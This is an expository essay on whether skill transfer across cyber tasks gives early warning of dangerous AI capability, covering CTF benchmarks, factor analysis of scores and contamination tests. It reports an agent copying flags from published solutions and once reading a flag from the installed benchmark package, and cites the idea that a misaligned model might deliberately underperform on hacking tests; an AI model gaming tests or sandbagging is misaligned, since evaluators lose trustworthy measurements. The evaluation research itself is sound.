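# Does the transfer of skills across tasks show that an AI model is dangerous?

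## What skill transfer is and what an early warning must do

Skill transfer means applying what was learned on one set of tasks to another. Researchers who assess AI models care about it mainly for safety reasons. A model that has learned to break into one practice system may have learned something it can use against many others, or only how to break into that one. If this kind of transfer appeared before a model could do serious damage, developers could treat it as an early warning.

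*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) describes a program that generates code-breaking exercises. In one of the easiest, the program shifts the letters of a secret text by a random number of places in the alphabet, from 1 to 25, and puts the result in a very short story. The model has to recover the secret. If it succeeds, the evaluator knows that it can solve this exercise and wants to know whether it can also solve the same cipher with a different shift, break any of the 49 other schemes in the collection, exploit a flaw in a web server or break into a company's network.

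An *instance* is one particular task with one particular answer, such as this text with this shift. A *skill* is an ability that helps on many instances, including new ones. *Transfer* is a gain on one set of tasks caused by learning on a different set. The causation is the hard part to establish, because a model can score well on both sets even if learning on one didn't help with the other.

Psychologists have long sorted transfer by distance. *Near transfer* reaches tasks that closely resemble the practised ones, and *far transfer* reaches tasks that differ in kind. *Cognitive Training*, a review of attempts to raise general mental ability through practice, gives the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). *A Special Issue Introduction* describes a taxonomy by Barnett and Ceci that breaks distance down into changes in the field of knowledge, the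 physical and social setting, the time elapsed, the purpose and the form of the task. In people, near transfer is common and far transfer very rare, according to *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a critique of mental training for athletes. This is only a weak reason for caution about far transfer in models, because a language model trains on far more varied material than any person reads.

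The distance between two tasks can also depend on which one the model practised. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared models trained on small puzzle grids with models trained on large ones. One type of model lost 44.2 points when it trained on small grids and was tested on large ones, but 13.6 points in the other direction. Another lost 58.5 points going from small to large and gained 11.1 going from large to small. So a claim that a skill "transfers" means little unless we know which tasks the model practised and which were new.

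### The cyber tasks and how researchers score them

Most of the evidence on dangerous skills comes from offensive cyber tasks, whose answers a computer can check. The most common is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a security exercise in which a contestant must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The code-breaking exercise above is one example, and others involve web applications, compiled programs or traces left on a disk. Their difficulty varies widely. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges for which the fastest human team's solving time ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. The question of transfer between such challenges is older than today's language models. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020) listed carrying knowledge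 from one class of CTF problems to another as future work.

Two other kinds of task use real software. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a security flaw, and *exploit development* means turning a known flaw into a working attack. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and benchmarks cover different parts of the sequence. CyberGym, as Yan describes it, gives the model a description of a flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, across 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. In ExploitGym, the model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must get from there to running unauthorised code. Terminology varies. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy from a company that tests models' hacking ability, uses "vulnerability research" for finding flaws in code and "vulnerability discovery and identification" only for spotting systems with flaws that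 are already public.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. MHBench, which has 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, is the closest to a cyber range among the benchmarks that Yan covers. Ten of its networks are based on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. A trial counts as a success if the model captures at least one critical asset.

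These tasks differ in more than difficulty. Irregular distinguishes a capability, defined by the goal or type of action, from a domain, the environment in which someone applies it. Finding and exploiting flaws in a web application seen only from outside is very different from doing so on an office computer running known software. A model can therefore transfer a skill to a very different task by pursuing the same goal in a new environment or a new goal in the same environment. A benchmark that varies only one of these gives no evidence about the other.

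Models do not produce the same answer every time, so researchers often let them try a task repeatedly. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model with a one-in-ten chance per attempt has a 57% chance over eight. A model can therefore have a high pass@k and still be very unreliable. When Muzsai and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 fifty of their exercises and a Python interpreter, it solved 92% of them at least once in eight attempts but only 38% in five or more of the eight, although content moderation cut some of its attempts short. One success in several attempts is enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but not for one whom a single mistake would expose.

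### Where the learning sits

A model that works through many steps with tools, usually called an agent, has several parts that can change with experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) writes an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), where Γ is the control flow that connects the parts, ψ the underlying language models, C the context (instructions and memory) and W the tools. Learning is then a function

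*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′,

which takes the present system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback *r* it received, and returns a changed system Π′. The survey also sorts learning by when it happens, during a task or between tasks. Put together, the two distinctions give three places where transfer can occur.

Transfer can occur within one attempt. In the Equifax case that inspired MHBench, the attackers exploited a flaw in a web server, found passwords stored in plain text, and used them to reach dozens of databases. An agent that finds a password on one machine and uses it on the next has transferred only a fact about that network, which is useless on any other. A method that the agent works out on the first machine and repeats on the second is closer to a skill, but it too is lost when the attempt ends unless the agent stores it.

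Agents can store what they learn between attempts as text or as a program. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that use what they learned in one task on future ones. One such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, updates a document of problem-solving strategies after each task without changing the language model itself. A *written skill* is a stored procedure that an agent loads when it meets a new task. People can read it, delete it or give it to a different model. An agent may still use its stored notes poorly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that on a benchmark built to test this, most agents lacked the memory management needed for real learning from experience.

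The third place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Muzsai and colleagues trained a small model on their generated exercises and then tested it on other collections. Every copy of a model includes whatever it learned this way, but nobody can read what it learned as they could read a page of notes. An evaluator therefore has to report which of the three the agent could use. A test of the model alone misses whatever a library of written skills would add, and a test with the library attached cannot by itself show that the model has learned anything.

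### Four explanations of a success on a new task

When a model solves a task it supposedly has not seen, it may have used a reusable cyber skill, remembered the answer, benefited from overlap with tasks it practised, or drawn on general ability, meaning whatever makes a model better at most tasks at once. This list of four is a reconstruction from several fields. The worry about remembered answers comes from work on evaluation, the worry about overlap from psychology, and the worry about general ability from work on cyber testing. Each explanation leads to a different pattern of gains.

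| Explanation | Same kind of task, new answer | Cyber tasks unlike the practised ones | Non-cyber tasks of similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | Gain disappears | No gain | No gain |
| Overlap with practised tasks | Gain stays | Gain shrinks or disappears | No gain |
| General ability | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain of similar size |
| Reusable cyber skill | Gain stays | Gain stays | Little or no gain |

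Remembered answers come from *contamination*, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the training data. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warned that test sets shared online can end up in training data by accident, and suggested that developers keep some tests private. Developers can also generate exercises at random, since a new key and a new flag make the old answer useless. A third defence is to test only on events later than the training data. The builders of SCONE-Bench, a set of attacks on blockchain programs, separated out the attacks that took place after the models' knowledge ended. A model that passes such a test can't have memorised the flag, but it may have memorised a recipe for that one cipher, which counts as overlap.

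Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on the elements tasks share. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out that when a new task resembles the practised one, a gain may come from a strategy that happens to fit both or from a real improvement in the underlying skill. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone, but it helps to sort the test tasks by how closely they resemble the training tasks and measure how quickly the gain shrinks as the resemblance decreases. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, high performance was concentrated in roughly 50, 25 and 10 families of puzzles for the three types of model, while many families stayed near zero, which is the pattern that overlap between tasks would produce.

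General ability is harder to rule out as the cause of a gain in cyber skill. A model that gets better at reading code will find more flaws in it, and will also write better accounting software. Irregular acknowledges that coding skill and cyber capability probably correlate strongly in AI systems, and it leaves general coding and planning out of its taxonomy partly because it sees no good place to draw the boundary. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions meant to separate offensive expertise from ordinary programming skill, though a strong general model may answer those well too. A matched set of non-cyber tasks is a better control. If a model's scores rise equally on both sets, general improvement is enough to explain the cyber gain. The gain may be just as dangerous, because an attack does the same harm whichever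 kind of ability made it possible.

The last of the four explanations is a reusable cyber skill, such as the habit of checking whether values that should be unpredictable really are, which helps against both badly built encryption and badly built website logins. The most convincing evidence for such a skill comes from an intervention in which researchers add training or written notes and see gains on dissimilar cyber tasks, then remove the training or notes and see the gains disappear. In practice, the four explanations mix, and a result usually makes some more plausible without ruling any out.

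### What an early warning must do

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, or if the model acted on its own. Shevlane and colleagues list cyber-offence as one, and include in it discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network and evading human and automated defenders. A CTF challenge tests the first two at most. An *early warning* is a measurement that changes before a model gains such a capability, soon enough to act on. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind measuring weaker models, either from earlier training runs or from experiments done in preparation for a larger model. Developers' safety policies rely on similar warnings when they set capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities that call for additional safety measures.

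A useful warning must come before the danger, seldom miss it and seldom raise a false alarm. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) quantifies all three requirements. The *lead* is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. A *miss* is an event with no alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases in which the alarm sounded but the ability never arrived.

Howe's experiment shows that a measurement can track an ability almost perfectly without giving usable warning, so lead time has to be measured separately. He trained thirty tiny language models that differed only in their random seed, and recorded when each one learned to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its earlier occurrence. In every run, a simpler internal component that attends to the immediately preceding symbol formed first. An alarm tied to that component came a median of 975 training steps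 before the ability, about 15% of the run. An alarm tied to the model's prediction error ranked the runs just as accurately, with a correlation of 0.977 for both alarms, but came only 50 steps before the ability.

An early warning is much less certain for large models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe two ways it could fail. The time between the warning sign and the danger may be shorter than the interval between tests, or both may appear together because a third factor produced them. General ability is an obvious candidate for that factor, so distinguishing it from a specific skill matters for warnings as well as for explanation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether precursors will always come before dangerous capabilities and predict them.

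An early warning usually misses a danger because the testing was weak. Success on a test proves that a model can do at least that much, but a model may fail only because the evaluators did not get the best out of it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. With better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt.

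One proposed remedy is to test for skills that a dangerous capability requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) would have standards bodies agree on "precursory capabilities", skills without which a given harmful action is impossible. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) contrasts these with companies' present thresholds, which are levels of capability and need not be causal ingredients of anything worse. Testing for necessary skills helps prevent misses, because a model with the dangerous capability must also have every skill it requires, and a good enough test will find them. False alarms remain possible, because many models may have one of these skills and never acquire the rest. Howe produced such false alarms deliberately. He built an artificial language in which the early skill was useful on its own and blocked ten models from ever learning the later ability, and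 the alarm went off for all ten. Requiring a second, behavioural sign at the same time eliminated the false alarms. Howe limits his claims to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors are already known. His method also depends on having models that certainly lack the ability, and frontier developers have few of those, so even the false-alarm rate is hard for them to estimate.

All of this concerns what a model *can* do. Shevlane and colleagues assign a separate kind of test to what it *tends* to do. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. Transfer of hacking skill can help show whether a model has such abilities, but it is not evidence that the model tends to attack anything.

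Warnings about tendencies must meet the same demands. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models as further training on narrow material made them behave badly more broadly. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the harmful behaviour crossed the threshold, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same time in 16 and after it in 4. The monitor also raised five alarms that counted as false when they sounded, but all five runs crossed the threshold later, so whether an alarm counts as false can depend on how long the run is followed.

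A model's ability to do something is distinct from its tendency to do it, but tests have trouble measuring the two separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists assessing both as one research area and acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. One reason, according to Barnett and Thiergart, is that a misaligned model might recognise a hacking test and deliberately do badly on it. A low score on unfamiliar tasks would then not be evidence that the model lacked the skill.

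## Patterns in scores across many models

Evaluators have published scores for thousands of models on dozens of tests. Researchers can use these scores to look for a separate cyber skill without training any models. If the models that do well on one hacking test also do well on others, but not especially well on chemistry or mathematics, then something specific to hacking probably helps them. If the same models lead on every test, general ability is the simpler explanation.

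### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores, is the usual statistical method for finding such patterns. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The analyst puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its typical spread, then computes the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A negative correlation means models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other.

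The analyst then assumes that a few hidden abilities, or factors, produce all the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes this as

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is one model's list of test scores, *f* is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, *L* holds the weights (called loadings) that say how much each ability matters for each test, and *e* is noise specific to each test. A score is therefore a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus noise. Only the scores are visible, so a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. The first factor is the one that accounts for the largest share of the variation.

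With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%, and the average of the squares across all the tests is the factor's share of the variation in the whole table. If all the loadings are positive, all the correlations must be positive too, which is why all-positive correlations suggest a common factor. Charles Spearman found such correlations in human test scores in 1904 and so proposed a single "general intelligence".

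The inference from correlated scores to a single cause is weaker. Spearman's critics have argued since 1916 that scores also correlate positively if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of those processes, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts. A factor can therefore summarise a set of scores without causing them.

Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Kearns shows that this amounts to setting the noise term *e* to zero. The components therefore include quirks of single tests, such as an odd answer format, so the percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable. These percentages also depend on the number of tests. If five tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, which is 20% even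 when the tests are uncorrelated. To avoid reading too much into chance patterns, analysts often use parallel analysis, which shuffles each column of the table at random and keeps only factors larger than those in the shuffled tables.

### One factor dominates most tables

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The benchmark closest to hacking was Terminal Bench, in which a model works at a computer's command line. Its loading was 0.834,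 so the common factor accounts for about 70% of the variation in models' scores on it.

This result makes general ability a plausible explanation for cyber scores, but it doesn't show that general ability explains them, because none of the ten benchmarks tests hacking. A dominant factor also describes only the tests included in the analysis. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern-completion puzzles, the scores hardly correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). An ability can therefore be almost unrelated to the general factor, and this might in principle be true of cyber ability.

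Kearns reviews three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ruan and colleagues (2024), which all found that scores on different tests have a lot in common.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis, three factors | 33% of the variation that the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, two factors | 65.6% of all variation |
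| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% of all variation |

Ilić and Gignac looked for the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge. They couldn't get a statistical model with those divisions to fit the scores. The model that fitted had one factor that contributed to scores on every test and a smaller one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. Burnell and colleagues did separate language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but their sample was small and their statistical model fitted badly by the usual standards.

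A large common factor across tests makes it harder to show that models have a specific skill. Kearns explains that scores are evidence of a mathematical ability only if mathematics tests correlate with each other, and do so more strongly than they correlate with, say, history trivia. The same two conditions apply to hacking. Evaluators often report that models do well on several cyber tests, which is relevant to the first condition, but checking the second also requires the same models' scores on non-cyber tests.

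### What the common factor may be

Kearns suspects that the large factor in these studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models trained on more data do better on most tests, and people have no known design setting with such a broad effect. An analysis that doesn't account for size will attribute the higher scores to an ability. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

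To separate the two, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The analysis used a statistical model in which size influences hidden abilities and those abilities influence scores. After accounting for complexity, this statistical model fit the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on principal components.

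Size does not fully explain general ability. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, it accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Two models with the same number of weights can differ greatly in the quality of their training data or in what developers did after the initial training. Kearns also says that the statistical model does not support conclusions about causes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating a strong first factor as a discovery about how models think.

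Release dates could also explain the correlations. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations for that reason alone. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the cells had a score, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of the best-covered tests. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. To remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line of score against release date for each test and analyzed only each model's distance from the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that score well for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others.

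Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Each figure rests on only seven models, which is very few for five tests, and the earlier group may have contained a wider range of strong and weak models. After September 2024, he had complete scores on four tests for only four models. The common factor's share fell to 64% among them, but he acknowledges that the apparent second factor is impossible to confirm with so few models. A decline would matter because early warnings concern the newest models, and a factor that dominates scores from strong and weak models together may explain much less of the difference among the strongest.

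### Cyber tests

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) came closest to a factor study of cyber scores. They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, using ten models that ranged from GPT-5.4 to small models specialised in security. The first principal component accounted for 95.25% of the variation and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along one dominant performance axis rather than measuring distinct cyber abilities.

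There are several reasons not to take this as evidence about hacking. The tasks ask for knowledge and analysis, such as rating the severity of a flaw or naming the group behind an attack, and none requires the model to break into anything. In four of the eight benchmarks, over 95% of the questions test knowledge. Another reason for caution is how easy some questions can be. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), one of the eight, covers the security of industrial control systems. One of its sample questions asks which technique is countered by restricting permissions on the registry, a store of system settings, and the correct option of the four is "Unauthorized Registry Modifications". A model needs little more than reading comprehension to get that right. The table also contains no tests from outside security, so the dominant axis could be general ability, security knowledge or both.

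The percentage depends on how the table is arranged. Berriche and colleagues describe a task-by-model table with standardised columns. If the columns are the models, a dominant component would mean that models do well on the same tasks and badly on the same others, which is a different finding from a common ability.

The audit by Berriche and colleagues is more convincing about how much a score depends on the procedure that produces it. On one task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the program ignored unreadable answers, it reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. On another benchmark, a setting that stopped output at the first line break cut Qwen3.6 off before it had answered anything, and removing the setting raised its score by 85.9 points. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same procedure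 to every benchmark, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one of them. On the computer-security questions of the general benchmark MMLU, all four security-specialised models fell by three to seven places.

One component can also account for most of the variation in scores even when benchmarks rank the models differently. Two of the benchmarks contain nearly the same pair of tasks, rating flaws and attributing attacks, yet their rankings of the ten models agreed only weakly (0.29 and 0.24, where 1 means the same order). This can happen if a few models score far below the rest on everything, because the gap between weak and strong models then accounts for most of the variation and the order among the strong models adds little. The 95% figure is therefore little help to an evaluator who wants to know which of two leading models is more dangerous.

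*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the broadest summary of scores on attack tasks. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one number per model, the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks include CTF challenges and cyber ranges from the UK's AI Security Institute and from OpenAI, along with Cybench, CyberGym and SCONE-Bench. Most of them measure exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence.

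Epoch's indices use item response models, which assign each AI model one ability and each test a difficulty. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability passes difficulty. The method can compare AI models that never took the same tests, if other models' results link those tests. It also requires an estimate of the highest achievable score on each test. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions of flaws are too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch AI treats 95% as full marks there. It uses 65% for ExploitGym, where many of the flaws don't permit the required attack. Most of the benchmarks use the success rate on a single attempt, but SCONE-Bench uses pass@8.

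Epoch AI built the index to settle a dispute about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests. On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), meaning that a model this strong would have been expected about 7 months later on that trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval of 1 to 5 months).

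Epoch AI says the dispute arose because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were near saturation and could not show how much better the later version was. Much of the measured jump came from harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The result is much weaker evidence about vulnerability discovery, for which Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark.

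The Cyber-ECI can't be used to test whether there is a separate cyber skill, because it assumes that a single ability underlies all the cyber scores. The 7-month lead also doesn't show that the model is further ahead in cyber ability than in general ability, since a model 7 months ahead on everything would have the same lead. To distinguish these cases, we would need the same model's position on a general index, with uncertainty estimates for both positions.

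### Holding general ability fixed

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two tests once a third has accounted for what it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cyber tests correlate at 0.80 across many models, and that each correlates at 0.85 with a general test. The partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28.

(The denominator is usually a product of two square roots, which are equal here because both cyber tests have the same correlation with the general one.) Most of the 0.80 correlation came from general ability. Among models with the same general score, those that do better on one cyber test still tend to do somewhat better on the other.

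The partial correlation of 0.28 depends heavily on how closely the cyber tests track the general test. If each cyber test correlated with the general test at 0.90 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be −0.05, and at 0.80 it would be 0.44. If a tenth of the variation in general test scores is noise, the cyber tests' correlation with true general ability is about 0.90, and the partial correlation disappears. With thirty models, the 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.10 to 0.59. An evaluator would need many models and a precise general test before a number like 0.28 could support a claim about cyber skill.

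None of the analyses above includes this calculation for attack tasks. Krakauer did something similar for general benchmarks by removing the first component from the scores on his five tests and correlating what remained of the scores. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and coding (0.53). Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one kind of ability at the expense of another.

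Much of this pattern is probably arithmetic. All five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two positive pairs are better evidence because they go against this tendency, though they come from only 19 models. A similar cluster of attack tasks, in a table with enough other tests and models, would be this method's best evidence of a distinct cyber ability.

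### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

Even a distinct cyber factor would not show that learning one task caused gains on another. Suppose that practice on web challenges never helps with code-breaking. If some developers can afford to train their models heavily on both and others can afford neither, the first group's models will still score higher on both tests. Scores on the two tests will then correlate strongly across developers, although no transfer has occurred.

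Shared training data can have the same effect. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers work towards known benchmarks. A model trained on many published solutions to CTF challenges may do well on both web and code-breaking challenges because it learned each from separate examples. Correcting for general ability would not remove this effect, because the advantage is confined to cyber tasks.

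The effect of test format on scores can also remain after that correction. Most CTF challenges require the model to run commands, keep track of a long session and submit a string in a fixed form, so a model that does this badly will fail many of them however much it knows about security. Refusals are a further problem in cyber tests, because a model that declines hacking requests will score low on every attack task but normally on other tasks. The remaining correlation between attack tasks would then partly reflect models' willingness to attempt them. Berriche and colleagues had the providers' content filters switched off for their two commercial models, partly to avoid this kind of failure, but a model can still refuse when the filters are off.

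Correlations can miss real transfer too, because they depend only on differences between models. If every developer added the same code-breaking exercises and this raised every model's score on web challenges by ten points, no correlation would change. On the other hand, Krakauer cites a theory of human intelligence in which abilities help each other grow. If this also happens in models, extensive transfer could itself produce the general factor. A table of scores is therefore compatible with either a great deal of transfer or none, and telling the two apart requires an experiment that changes what a model learns.

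Someone mainly concerned with warning could argue that the cause doesn't matter. If one factor lies behind most scores, general scores will predict cyber scores, and developers can watch the general scores without knowing whether any skill transferred. Ruan and colleagues offer some support for this. They used components from ordinary benchmarks to predict performance on more complex tasks, and forecast the performance of stronger models from weaker ones. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.85 means that general test scores account for 72% of the variance in cyber test scores across models.

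The remaining errors are large. At a correlation of 0.85, the typical error in predicting a cyber score from a general score is about 53% of the error from guessing the average every time. The most important errors for a warning are models with much more cyber ability than their general scores suggest, and a monitor that relied on general scores alone would miss them. The correlation also comes from models trained on broadly similar mixtures of material. A developer could train a model intensively on exploit development and raise its cyber scores while barely changing its general scores, and evaluators would have no reason to expect this from past scores.

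## Tests that separate a skill from a remembered answer

Correlations across models can't show how one model solved one task. The model may have succeeded because its training data was contaminated, and contamination comes in degrees. The model may remember the flag, the steps of a published solution (a write-up), or only that a certain trick usually solves challenges of a certain kind. The last is hard to distinguish from the ordinary knowledge that human experts also rely on.

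An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, which Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) treat as a separate problem in *CTFusion*. They added web search to the agent D-CIPHER and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past competition challenges. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 cases in which the agent went to an existing solution, and in 63 it copied the flag. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from there. Cutting off internet access stops this but doesn't affect what the model already remembers.

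Logs can also help separate a skill from a remembered answer. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, recording when the agent first exploited the target and where the flag first appeared. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, but the logs showed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of them, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking considerably.

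Few of the other flags clearly came from memory. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from training. So outright recall explains fewer than one in a hundred of the recovered flags. But a model that remembers a write-up and carries out its steps leaves much the same log as one that discovered the steps itself. To tell the two apart, evaluators need tasks whose solutions the model can't have read.

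### Private and recent tasks

The simplest defence is to keep the tasks secret. Irregular builds most of its challenges in-house for this reason and usually makes the flag a random string that nobody could guess. For *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) wrote 11 web challenges, kept them and their solutions unpublished until after testing, and generated a new flag for every trial.

A model can't have memorized the flag or write-up for a private task, but the technique that solves it may still be in textbooks. The easiest of the 11 challenges used a basic form of SQL injection, a well-documented way of smuggling database commands into a web form, and six models solved it in 29 of 30 trials. None of them solved the hardest, which required several steps and gave almost no feedback. All 11 challenges were equally new to the models, so we can't tell from newness alone how much a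 solution depends on familiar techniques. Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble public ones.

Another way to guard against remembered answers is to test on tasks newer than the training data, as SCONE-Bench did. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five CTF competitions while the contests were still running and no write-ups existed. Three models, including GPT-4.1, solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench.

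Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have contributed to this gap, but the gap would also appear if the live challenges were harder. To hold difficulty constant, they reran two of the models on NYU CTF Bench with an added instruction not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. Successes fell from 49 of 360 to 35 of 360. This is weak evidence of contamination because the 95% interval for the drop is about −1 to 9 percentage points, if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate security knowledge, which would lower the score even without contamination.

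Once contestants publish their solutions to a recent task, the next generation of models can train on them. An evaluator who wants to compare models over several years therefore has to keep changing the test.

### Generated and rewritten tasks

A program can produce new tasks indefinitely, as with the cryptography exercises of Muzsai and colleagues. Because the keys and flags are new, a model can't rely on remembered answers, but it could still have memorised a recipe for each of the program's templates. A stricter test would use templates the model had not practised on.

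The opposite approach is to keep a task's solution and change the task's appearance. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 challenges written in Python. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, turned each challenge into a family of 24 versions with the same flaw. Some versions rename every variable and function. Others add loops, branches or functions that never affect the result, or misleading comments, or all of these together. The most heavily altered versions also went through an obfuscator, a program that encrypts the text in the code and compresses the whole file. Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs per version.

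| Version of the challenge | Share of runs that solved it |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| One kind of redundant code or comment | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| All four kinds combined | 64.0% |
| All four kinds combined, with new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming everything made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on recognisable names. The large drops are harder to interpret. In 97.9% of failures, the model hit the limit on how much text it could process in one run. If the models had merely memorised the originals, we might expect them to submit wrong flags instead. They made nearly twice as many tool calls on the combined versions as on the originals (8,776 against 4,440). Honarvar and colleagues conclude that rewriting mostly increased the amount of work needed, and that some of the failed runs might succeed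 with a higher limit.

Three of the 16 challenges also raise the averages, because they only require the model to run the program it receives, and nearly every model solved them however heavily the code was obfuscated. If we count those three as always solved, the success rate on the other 13 under obfuscation was only about 5% to 12%.

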